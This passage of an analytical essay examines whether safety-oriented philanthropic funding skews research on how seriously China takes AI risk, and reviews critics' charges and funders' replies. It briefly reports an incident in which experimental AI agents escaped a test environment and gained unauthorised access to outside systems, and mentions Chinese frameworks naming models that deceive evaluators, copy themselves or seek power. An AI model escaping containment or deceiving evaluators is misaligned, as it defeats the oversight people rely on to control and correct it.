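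In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and two co-authors were at GovAI. Both organisations have received money from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. The paper's acknowledgements name no funder.

Concordia AI, whose funders are unknown, is harder to classify. Its *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

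Open Philanthropy has also supported groups that stress rivalry with China, including the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which received a three-year grant for AI policy in 2022. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) has a chapter on how advanced Chinese AI threatens American national security and another assessing current Chinese systems. Unless Open Philanthropy extended the grant, it ended before the report appeared, so it may not have paid for that work.

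The other four analysts have no known safety-oriented funding. One is Kendra Schaefer of Trivium. Another is SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm whose study of Chinese companies appears in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The China Media Project published Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* in a reader-supported newsletter. Colville wrote *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* as an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which the Australian government founded and helps to fund. The China Media Project and ASPI may have other donors who care about AI safety.

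| Work | Funding | On Chinese concern about AI risk | Policy recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, newsletters | No public list of funders | Growing official attention, but a state-affiliated think tank ranks loss of control medium to low | Little in the newsletters; the founder proposes shared red lines and emergency protocols |
| Sheehan and Singer | Open Philanthropy grant to Sheehan's project | Growing attention to catastrophic risk; development still comes first | None |
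| Singer and colleagues | Carnegie; no grant identified for this paper | CnAISDA's emergence is pivotal, but it faces domestic challenges | Not compared |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | None named; some authors' employers are grantees of Open Philanthropy and Tallinn | Moderate overlap with American concern about dangerous capabilities | Official talks, standards discussions, industry cooperation and track 2 dialogue |
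| CNAS | Past Open Philanthropy grantee; no grant identified for this report | Mainly about the threat from Chinese AI | No separate chapter of recommendations |
| Schaefer, on the Trivium China Podcast | Business and investor clients | Serious, but China rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem | None; she sees obstacles to a robust dialogue |
| SemiAnalysis, in The Indian Express | Commercial research firm | Official guidance names control risks, but companies disclose few tests | None reported |
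| Lingua Sinica | Readers; other income unclear | Official rhetoric is no proof of sincerity or effective rules | Caution about following China's lead |
| Colville | ASPI, partly Australian government | Companies withhold details of safety tests | Not compared |

This table doesn't prove either side right, because a critic or a defender of the field could choose nine other publications that better support their view. It also includes only one work from the rivalry side. It does suggest that analysts disagree partly because the engagement researchers mostly study what officials and institutions have written, while the more sceptical analysts mostly study what companies do.

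### Description and recommendation

Concordia AI's newsletter separates description from interpretation by putting its own reading of events in paragraphs headed "Implications". One issue reported that Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice-premier, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat, in a speech at Davos in January 2025. Anyone can check that against the speech. Under "Implications", Concordia inferred that China was more worried than before and still hoped to avoid an unconstrained arms race. That is a reasonable reading, but Ding was addressing foreigners, and a call for restraint also suits a government that objects to American export controls. Concordia acknowledged that his remarks fitted that objection.

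The writers' word choices show their hopes. They called one ministry's plan for standards a "promising signal" and a planning agency's reference to safety "the most positive signal" from that year's legislative meeting. But they also reported the bad news that the government's main work report did not address AI safety and that a general AI law appeared distant.

Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations to study what each country says to its own people, which reduces the danger of mistaking diplomacy for policy. However, they discussed only areas of strong or moderate overlap. Areas of weak overlap, including privacy, liability and risk assessment, appear only in a summary table.

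The paper also rates the overlap on "dangerous capabilities" as moderate, but that category combines AI that helps people make weapons, attacks computers, persuades people or escapes human control, and concern differs greatly within it. Siddiqui and colleagues found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from control, and much more discussion of both among Americans. A TC260 standard mentioned AI-made chemical or biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. A reader who saw only the overall rating would probably overestimate Chinese worry about losing control of AI.

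The American half of the comparison has a weakness unrelated to funding. Documents from federal agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American quotations, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump rescinded the order before the paper came out. As Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged, some of the overlap is therefore between Chinese policy and an American policy that no longer exists.

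Siddiqui and colleagues' recommendations depend more on the goal of promoting dialogue. For example, they proposed official talks on testing dangerous models because both countries want models tested. Someone less keen on dialogue could draw the opposite conclusion from the same agreement, since governments that already agree on something may gain little by discussing it. They cautioned that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. They also suggested that IDAIS discuss how AI could improve safety. Siddiqui's employer runs IDAIS, so he had a conflict of interest on that point regardless of who funded the paper.

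Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, has made his own recommendations outside its surveys. The Cognitive Revolution lists his opinion article in *Time*, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The title describes China's attitude and then recommends that the United States share it. A reader could accept the description and still think the United States should respond by tightening export controls.

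### Following one claim to its source

Sheehan and Singer's claim that Framework 2.0 covers loss of human control over AI is easy to check. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, guided the project and posted the text in Chinese and English. Tsinghua CISS quotes the main passage in a bilingual set of definitions. Framework 2.0 states that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that a system might then acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

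Sheehan and Singer quoted a milder passage, from an appendix on keeping humans in charge of final decisions. They also mentioned the drafters' proposals for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. If they had wanted to exaggerate Chinese alarm, they would have done better to quote the passage about self-awareness.

The drafters use *shikong*, the Chinese term for loss of control, both for losing control of AI and for losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which they fear terrorists could get from a model. An analyst who only counted uses of the term would confuse fear of terrorists with fear of AI. Sheehan and Singer distinguished the two uses.

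The worry predated 2025. According to Concordia AI, a researcher at a government cybersecurity centre had already drawn attention to the first framework's provisions on loss of human control. AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has an unofficial copy of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, so readers can compare the versions.

The claim about the text is correct. Whether the text reflects real concern is a matter of judgement, which left Sheehan and Singer more room for optimism. They asked whether the framework was meant mainly for foreigners and so might be little more than diplomacy. The official English translation and the first version's stated aim of promoting consensus among governments suggested a foreign audience. But TC260 produced a draft plan of standards based on the first version within four months, and the second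 version came out during a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's main audience was Chinese, which makes it better evidence of real concern. They also concluded that the framework did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement, which would disappoint a funder hoping for one.

A warning in the framework may be sincere and still have low priority, since the framework covers nearly 30 risks and is not binding. Sheehan and Singer noted that the Communist Party's wish to control political content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. The think tank ranking that Concordia reported also suggests low priority. Readers can compare Concordia's summary with ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding's translation of what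 appears to be the same report.

SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results at or before launch. The firm acknowledged that China's latest framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but found that it contains no mandatory requirements tied to a model's capability. The study does not show that Chinese companies care less about safety than American ones, because it gave no comparable figures for American developers and the Chinese companies may test their models privately.

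Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States. A year later, companies still had no duties tied to capability. The forecast was not simply wrong, since it was broader than that and China had already put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect. But anyone who took it to mean that binding rules on loss of control were close would have been too hopeful.

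### Grants for export-control research

Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety a grant for export-control research, and Open Philanthropy supported work on chips at RAND and CNAS. Safety-oriented philanthropies also funded the IDAIS dialogues. Donors would have little reason to fund both kinds of work if they wanted only to make China look like a willing partner or only to hold it back.

But these grants do not show that either body of work is sound. A donor who fears catastrophe may want an international agreement, as well as chip controls in case no agreement comes. Some chip research could serve both purposes, since a mechanism that detects how a chip is being used could help enforce a sales ban or verify a treaty. Researchers on both sides might then share the donor's assumption that advanced AI could soon be catastrophic, and have little reason to test it.

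The two literatures also tend to cover different questions, so neither is much use for correcting the other. The main chapters of CNAS's *Red Lines* are about what Chinese AI can do and how it threatens the United States, while Sheehan and Singer write about what Chinese officials and experts fear.

People who study competition with China and people who study engagement also have ties to each other. Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET, which is better known for research on competition with China than for dialogue. But a CSET staff member gave Siddiqui and colleagues the AGORA classification of risks and policies that they adapted to look for common ground.

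### Bias, selection and a small field

If pressure from funders affected these descriptions of China, grantees would tend to leave out discouraging findings, but in these examples they often include them. This is only weak evidence against pressure, because authors can admit small problems to make a hopeful message more convincing. Comparing the same author's work before and after a grant would be more informative. Sheehan's 2024 and 2025 articles reach similar conclusions, but both came after Open Philanthropy's first grant to his project in March 2022, so his writing on China from before that grant would be the natural baseline.

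Selection is easier to see, especially in the questions researchers ask. Siddiqui and colleagues set out to find common ground. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned about human extinction from AI, made a similar choice in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which was not meant to cover unpromising signals.

Researchers may also agree because the evidence supports them. Schaefer reached a similar view of Chinese concern partly from a different source. On the Trivium China Podcast, she cited an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, that discussed some existential risks and implied that American laboratories were hypocritical. Chinese specialists also noticed the change in Framework 2.0. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, who thought its aim had moved from preventing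 risks to keeping technology under human control. He published this view on the Cyberspace Administration's website, where he was unlikely to criticise the framework, but he had no need to please an American philanthropy.

This agreement is limited. Schaefer expects China to respond to a major security incident by restricting the release of its models and keeping quiet about what happened, as it did with COVID-19. That would make cooperation difficult even with a government that took the risk seriously. In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino finds evidence for the views that China is less concerned than the West and that it has been won over to AI safety, but thinks the reality is messier than either view suggests.

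There are also few specialists, so several publications may depend on the same people's work. Siddiqui and colleagues collected government documents partly from Concordia AI's 2023 survey. They thanked Singer, Elmgren and Guest for comments, and MIRI cites those three authors' paper on CnAISDA. Singer and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng are both listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Kristy Loke, one of Siddiqui's co-authors, also contributed to an Asia Society article on how China is coping with limits on its computing power (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). If Concordia missed a type of document in 2023, several later authors could have missed it too, whoever paid them.

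Dialogues can also produce some of the evidence that researchers later collect. When experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a Chinese national laboratory, wrote about the first framework, they quoted a warning from the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Concordia then included their article in its reporting on Chinese experts' views of AI risk. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes IDAIS statements as evidence of what American and Chinese representatives have jointly acknowledged. The Chinese concern may be real, since dialogues are partly meant to change people's minds, but it is not independent of the philanthropies that fund IDAIS.

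In these nine examples, the choice of questions and the shortage of specialists explain the lean toward engagement better than pressure does. Some researchers show this lean in what they set out to find and what they recommend, but the descriptions that can be checked are mostly accurate.

### What a proper audit would need

Auditors would need to register a rule for selecting publications before reading them, as medical researchers register trials before starting them. The rule might include every English-language report, article or newsletter from 2022 to 2026 that makes a claim about how worried Chinese officials are about losing control of AI. The auditors would then record separately who funded each publication, its authors' project and their employer.

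People who did not know the authors or funders would code the texts. They would score the level of Chinese concern each text describes separately from the policy it recommends, ideally without seeing the recommendations first. At least two people would code each text, and the auditors would report how often they agreed beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

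Kappa measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agreed on 80 per cent of texts and would have agreed on 50 per cent by chance, kappa would be (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Siddiqui and colleagues reported no such measure. Two of them rated each area of overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, so readers cannot tell how often the two differed.

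A test of whether funded research leans toward engagement would compare it with work by analysts who have similar skills in Chinese but no safety-oriented funding. Such analysts are hard to find, and some, such as Trivium, sell much of their work to subscribers. The comparison would also have to match subjects and dates, since a 2022 report on chips is little help in interpreting a 2025 standards document.

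The small size of the field limits what an audit could detect. Suppose 60 per cent of funded publications and 40 per cent of the others describe Chinese concern as serious. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap, each group would need about this many publications:

7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

That assumes the publications are independent. If each author wrote four, and scores for the same author's publications had a correlation of 0.6, the number required would be 2.8 times as large (1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 263 publications by 66 authors in each group, which may be more than the field has. Detecting a much larger gap, between 70 and 30 per cent, would take only about 58 publications by 15 authors in each group. A realistic audit could therefore find a strong tilt but might well miss a moderate one.

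The auditors could judge which group was right by checking a random sample of quotations against the Chinese originals and scoring forecasts with dates, such as Sheehan and Singer's about binding standards or Schaefer's about the response to a major incident.

Nobody appears to have published an audit like this. A report publicised by the Human Rights Foundation on a related subject, Western research ties with China, reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. That count cannot show whether researchers described Chinese policy accurately, and a centre may stay silent because it works on something else.

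## What critics have charged, and how funders and grantees have replied

Critics have charged that safety-oriented donors buy influence for one ideology, that their network serves Beijing, and that the donors want to protect AI companies in which they have a stake. These charges are mostly about AI safety groups in general, but they matter for engagement research because it depends on many of the same donors and because some of the think tanks that critics name, such as RAND and Georgetown's CSET, also study China.

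The critics' evidence varies in strength. Some critics document payments, which create a potential conflict of interest because the recipient has something to lose. Others document personal ties, such as a marriage or a former job, which show only that one person had a chance to influence another. The weakest evidence is that two groups want the same policy, since they may both worry about the same danger.

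### Influence for one ideology

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

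Open Philanthropy and Horizon did not dispute the payments, but they denied that the donor's beliefs shaped the fellowship. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the organisation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Applicants who read this would probably have seen concern about catastrophe as an advantage but not a requirement. This could have affected who became a fellow, and therefore the advice that senators received.

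Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told Politico that they worried about what lawmakers would neglect. Raji feared that a focus on extinction would draw attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Her complaint also applies to research on China, since Coefficient Giving's call for proposals excluded work without major relevance to catastrophe. Levine replied that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophic risk, but he did not say what share of the funding they received.

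The think tanks mostly defended their editorial independence. CSET's spokeswoman said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. RAND's spokesman said strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. Neither statement addresses financial independence. CSET's spokeswoman acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was its largest donor, and Politico reported that it supplied almost all of CSET's money. CNAS said it accepted funds from a broad range of sources and took no institutional positions. This reply addresses the financial concern better, although one of CNAS's Open Philanthropy grants went specifically to Paul Scharre, a researcher who later advocated licensing advanced AI.

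Politico came closest to connecting a grant with a policy in the case of Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND. In April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said Alstott made this request because the proposal was not final, and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. The grant could have encouraged the proposal, or Open Philanthropy could have chosen RAND because people there already held such views.

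RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the grant at his discretion, and he too recommended licensing to Congress. He had previously been CSET's founding director and a technology adviser in the Biden White House. In September 2025, Fox News (2025) quoted an unnamed former Defense Department official as saying that Matheny had deliberately placed people with an "AI-doomerism worldview" in government and among its contractors.

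The main evidence was a 2017 speech in which Matheny told an effective altruism forum that government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists and that even junior staff could have great influence. He also recommended working for think tanks and government contractors. The speech is good evidence of what he wanted at the time, but it does not show whom he later hired or whether he changed any research. Fox News named no hire or report as an example.

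RAND's spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. The spokesperson also said existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. That may be true of RAND as a whole, which studies many effects of AI, but Matheny had publicly urged Congress to address long-term AI risks.

RAND also said that Matheny had no role in writing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that its researchers had contributed technical expertise at policymakers' request. When Siddiqui and colleagues later looked for common ground with China, they took many of their quotations about American concern from that order. Some of the American concern they found may therefore have come from RAND researchers, who shared a donor with the employers of Siddiqui and colleagues.

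The attacks became more frequent in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower AI development. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, accused organisations linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations could make the United States less competitive. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards, a reporter for the Spanish news agency EFE. Sankar argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims the right to restrict everyone else for their own good.

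Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo circulating in the White House that month. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". The adviser named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the movement's network. A section on "The Anthropic knot" covered personal ties, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, but did not directly connect any of them to Dario Amodei.

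Anthropic's leaders have responded by distancing themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has also denied being a member of the movement. These denials do little to answer the charge, because a network of donors, officials and researchers could influence policy whether or not its members called themselves effective altruists.

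In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for slowing AI. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. About 1,300 employees of AI companies then signed an open letter calling for a slowdown. The Review linked the organisations supporting the letter and the outside researchers who investigated the incident to effective altruism. Its evidence included grants, previous jobs, forum accounts, a marriage and past romantic relationships.

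A calculation shows why ties like these are weak evidence of a plan. Suppose one in five people connected with AI safety has a past link to effective altruism, and an investigator checks ten people at each organisation. If the links were distributed at random, the investigator would find at least one at this share of organisations:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

The one-in-five figure is invented and is probably too low for this field. One would expect to find a link at almost every organisation even if no one had coordinated.

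Some of the links the Review cites are also weaker evidence than they seem. It noted that Longview Philanthropy, where one of the letter's supporters had worked, had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but he worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX's collapse in 2022. The Review's best evidence of planning is that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. This shows he had arranged publicity in advance, as people with a message often do, but not that anyone had manufactured the incident he was worried about. OpenAI had acknowledged that incident before any researchers with safety-oriented donors published their findings.

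The Review conceded that slowing AI might reduce existential risk, but suspected that the network had other, unspecified motives. It printed no replies from the people it accused.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire effective altruism, defended the movement in a Project Syndicate column, published in Spanish as *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He argued that the Trump administration had misunderstood people who want to save lives and reduce suffering. He cited a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Sixty-one per cent would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and 35 per cent into long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He added that he had often criticised the attention some effective altruists gave to extinction.

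Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years. He also thought that people sometimes misinterpreted effective altruism because its ideas were "just strange enough", and that the movement could explain them better.

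Singer and Robinson rebut the claim that effective altruists care only about AI, but not the claim that effective altruist donors have a lot of influence over AI policy. A donor could spend a tenth of its budget on AI and still be the largest funder of a small field. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn account for a large share of the known grants for engagement research, and the amount they give to malaria prevention doesn't change that share.

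### Service to Beijing

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a 75-minute public discussion on AI and human extinction at the Capitol. The speakers included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined them online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Critics objected to discussing AI policy with Chinese experts who have ties to their government. Every US–China track 2 dialogue on AI involves such discussions, though typically in private.

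Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) quoted several critics. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, objected that Sanders was giving China a say in how the United States handled AI just after Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but that Americans should not discuss them with an adversary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

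These critics are right that the Chinese speakers have official roles. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry, and Zeng has ties to the same committee. The critics did not report that anyone had paid Sanders or the other speakers.

Sanders pointed to Trump's planned visit to Beijing and replied that if Trump could meet Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China", according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He thought the two countries could compete and still cooperate to make AI safe. His reply gained some support in September, when Bessent himself took part in talks with China that included AI. Bessent could answer that official negotiators protect American interests in a way that a senator's guests do not.

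The speakers' official roles affect the value of their remarks as evidence. Experts with access to the Chinese government can tell Americans about its thinking and take their concerns back to it, but they also have reason to avoid contradicting official policy in front of a foreign audience. Organisers of track 2 dialogues face this difficulty whoever pays for the meeting.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript. Zeng agreed that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results, and said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe. Xue called international efforts fragmented and admitted weaknesses in China's own regulations. He also dismissed talk of an AI race between the two countries as an "inaccurate narrative", a position that suits a government that wants fewer American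 restrictions. He said the two countries should look for "safe zones" of common interest, such as shared safety standards.

The Dossier's *Bernie's Beijing Panel and the Horseshoe AI Doomers*, a partisan newsletter article, linked the panel to effective altruism. It placed Sanders, Tegmark, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and the Chinese speakers in one coalition seeking to halt American technological progress. Its main evidence is that they all support restraint or cooperation. It mentioned groups backed by effective altruist donors but gave no amounts and identified no payment connecting those donors to China. It also exaggerated how much the coalition's supposed members agreed. Sanders had proposed a ban on new American AI data centres, but neither Chinese speaker mentioned such a ban in the remarks that Pekingnology collected, and Zeng said he did not object to powerful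 AI as such.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) is a more serious attempt to trace the funding. The institute, which campaigns for American leadership in computing, described the panel as the culmination of a foreign influence campaign. It identified three sources of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, non-profits funded by the Shanghai-based American businessman Neville Roy Singham, and European billionaires who give to American advocacy groups.

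The institute documented that Xue and Zeng had both appeared repeatedly in Chinese state media, and that Zeng had written opinion articles for China Daily and Global Times. These appearances suggest that Chinese editors found their views acceptable, which is a reason not to treat them as dissidents or neutral observers. But the institute also wrote that Xue had used the Senate panel to repeat his criticism of American export controls, and Pekingnology's collection of his remarks contains no mention of them. It also said he had made the criticism on Chinese television less than three months before the panel, but the interview was in February 2025, 14 months before. Both mistakes make the panel look more like part of a coordinated campaign.

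The payments the institute documented went to other organisations. Its clearest example is a grant from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a halt to new data centres. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill with similar aims 107 days later. The institute did not say that Wyss gave the money for work on AI. Large foundations support so many American advocacy groups that some of their grantees would probably be among any 230 signatories. The institute also left open whether the three sources of influence had formally coordinated.

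Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, previously worked for Bessent at the Treasury and for Riot Platforms, a digital-asset and AI infrastructure company. He therefore has professional ties to both a critic of the panel and an industry that a ban on data centres would hurt. In the report, he urges policymakers to find out who funds campaigns against data centres but does not list the institute's own funders.

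Congressional investigators have concentrated on Singham. Jason Smith, chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, subpoenaed BreakThrough News, Tricontinental and The People's Forum after they failed to provide documents, according to the committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits*. On 22 September 2026, Smith and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Treasury and the tax authorities to investigate whether tax-exempt groups had helped pay for opposition to data centres. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* that the chairmen accused the Chinese Communist Party of running an influence campaign through such groups and social media.

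The three organisations subpoenaed in these inquiries are left-wing media and education groups, and the suspicion is that Chinese interests are behind Singham's donations to them. Engagement research involves different groups and different money, most of which, as far as is known, comes from wealthy people in the West who worry about AI.

It is reasonable to investigate foreign influence over American AI policy. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) notes that OpenAI banned accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres. OpenAI thought the users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. It did not conclude that ordinary opposition to data centres came from abroad.

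The table compares the main payments that critics have documented, with their relevance to research on China.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Reported by | Relevance to research on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million, in two grants (2019 and 2021) | Politico | Studies Chinese AI, among other subjects |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $15.5 million (2023) | Politico | The grants were for AI risk and biosecurity |
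| Open Philanthropy | First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million (2022) | Politico | Some fellows worked at think tanks that study China |
| FTX Future Fund | Longview Philanthropy | $17.9 million | The Stanford Review | Indirect: Longview is a grantmaker |
| Singham | Six American non-profits | About $278 million (2017–2023) | Bitcoin Policy Institute | Not safety-oriented funding |
| Wyss Foundation | Americans for Financial Reform's charitable arm | $1.3 million (2024) | Bitcoin Policy Institute | Not safety-oriented funding |

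The largest safety-oriented payments in the table went to CSET, and were about 20 times the combined disclosed grants to the Safe AI Forum, Sheehan's project at Carnegie and the Oxford China Policy Lab. CSET covers many subjects, so the comparison overstates how much went to China work. Still, a donor who wanted to serve Beijing would have had little reason to spend so much on a centre that American officials consult about competing with China.

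The Bitcoin Policy Institute recommended a law requiring American non-profits to disclose foreign money for policy advocacy. Such a law might apply to some of Tallinn's grants to American groups, because he is Estonian. It would probably not apply to grants from Moskovitz and Tuna, who are American, although Coefficient Giving, which they fund, is at least as important to the field as Tallinn.

### Commercial motive

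The China Daily writer who called Amodei's proposal a bid for profit implied that slowing AI would protect American companies. American critics say the reverse, and The Dossier claimed that only China would benefit from an American slowdown. Both claims can be true only if a slowdown would help America's leading AI companies while hurting the country as a whole, which neither writer showed. Amodei wanted other countries to slow down too, and the effect on each country would depend heavily on whether China did.

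Raji told Politico in 2023 that she feared experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring in a licensing system that only a few companies could afford, which would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those two companies and give an advantage to start-ups and researchers with less dangerous systems.

Who is right depends on which companies would need a licence. Suppose a licence costs $5 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million. If the law covered only the most powerful models, the start-up would pay nothing at first, as Levine argued, but it would have to pay once it tried to build a model that could compete with those of the largest companies, which is Raji's concern. They could both be right about the same law,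 because their dispute is partly about timing.

Some evidence counts against the idea that Anthropic was behind the push for licensing. In June 2023 its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". That September, RAND's Matheny, who recommended licensing, joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

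Moskovitz answered the charge of personal profit by saying that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to make advanced AI safer. He promised that any returns would go "entirely" to philanthropy. If he keeps that promise, he has little personal reason to favour research that raises Anthropic's value. The foundation he finances would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well, so the promise reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

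Levine said that Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, had no financial interest in Anthropic. But Muehlhauser was one of the company's four directors at the time, and directors normally owe duties to a company even if they own no shares. Most engagement research falls under AI governance, so his two roles created a potential conflict of interest whenever he considered a grant for work that could affect Anthropic, such as a study of Chinese competitors or export controls. No evidence has emerged that this affected a grant to engagement research.

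Many of the critics have commercial interests too. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Sacks's venture firm had to sell some of its AI holdings when he joined the government, but still has stakes in Elon Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some administration officials were worried enough to look privately into whether Sacks could profit by blocking regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, has also urged Trump to regulate lightly. Curi and Caputo quoted a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and called the effective altruists' claims about AI safety "bullshit". These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims as carefully as the donors'.

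A chip company could also complain that safety-oriented donors pay for research that costs it sales in China. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have both funded work on export controls or the chips they cover. The company could also point to Matheny, who went from leading CSET, which Open Philanthropy almost entirely funded, to coordinating technology and national security policy in the White House in 2021 and 2022. The first major controls on AI chips followed in October 2022. But many American officials wanted to slow China's military progress for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe, so they might have imposed the controls without any of this research. Drafts of the rules, and the studies that officials cited in them, would be better evidence of the donors' influence than Matheny's career.

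## Disclosure rules, actual practice and other safeguards

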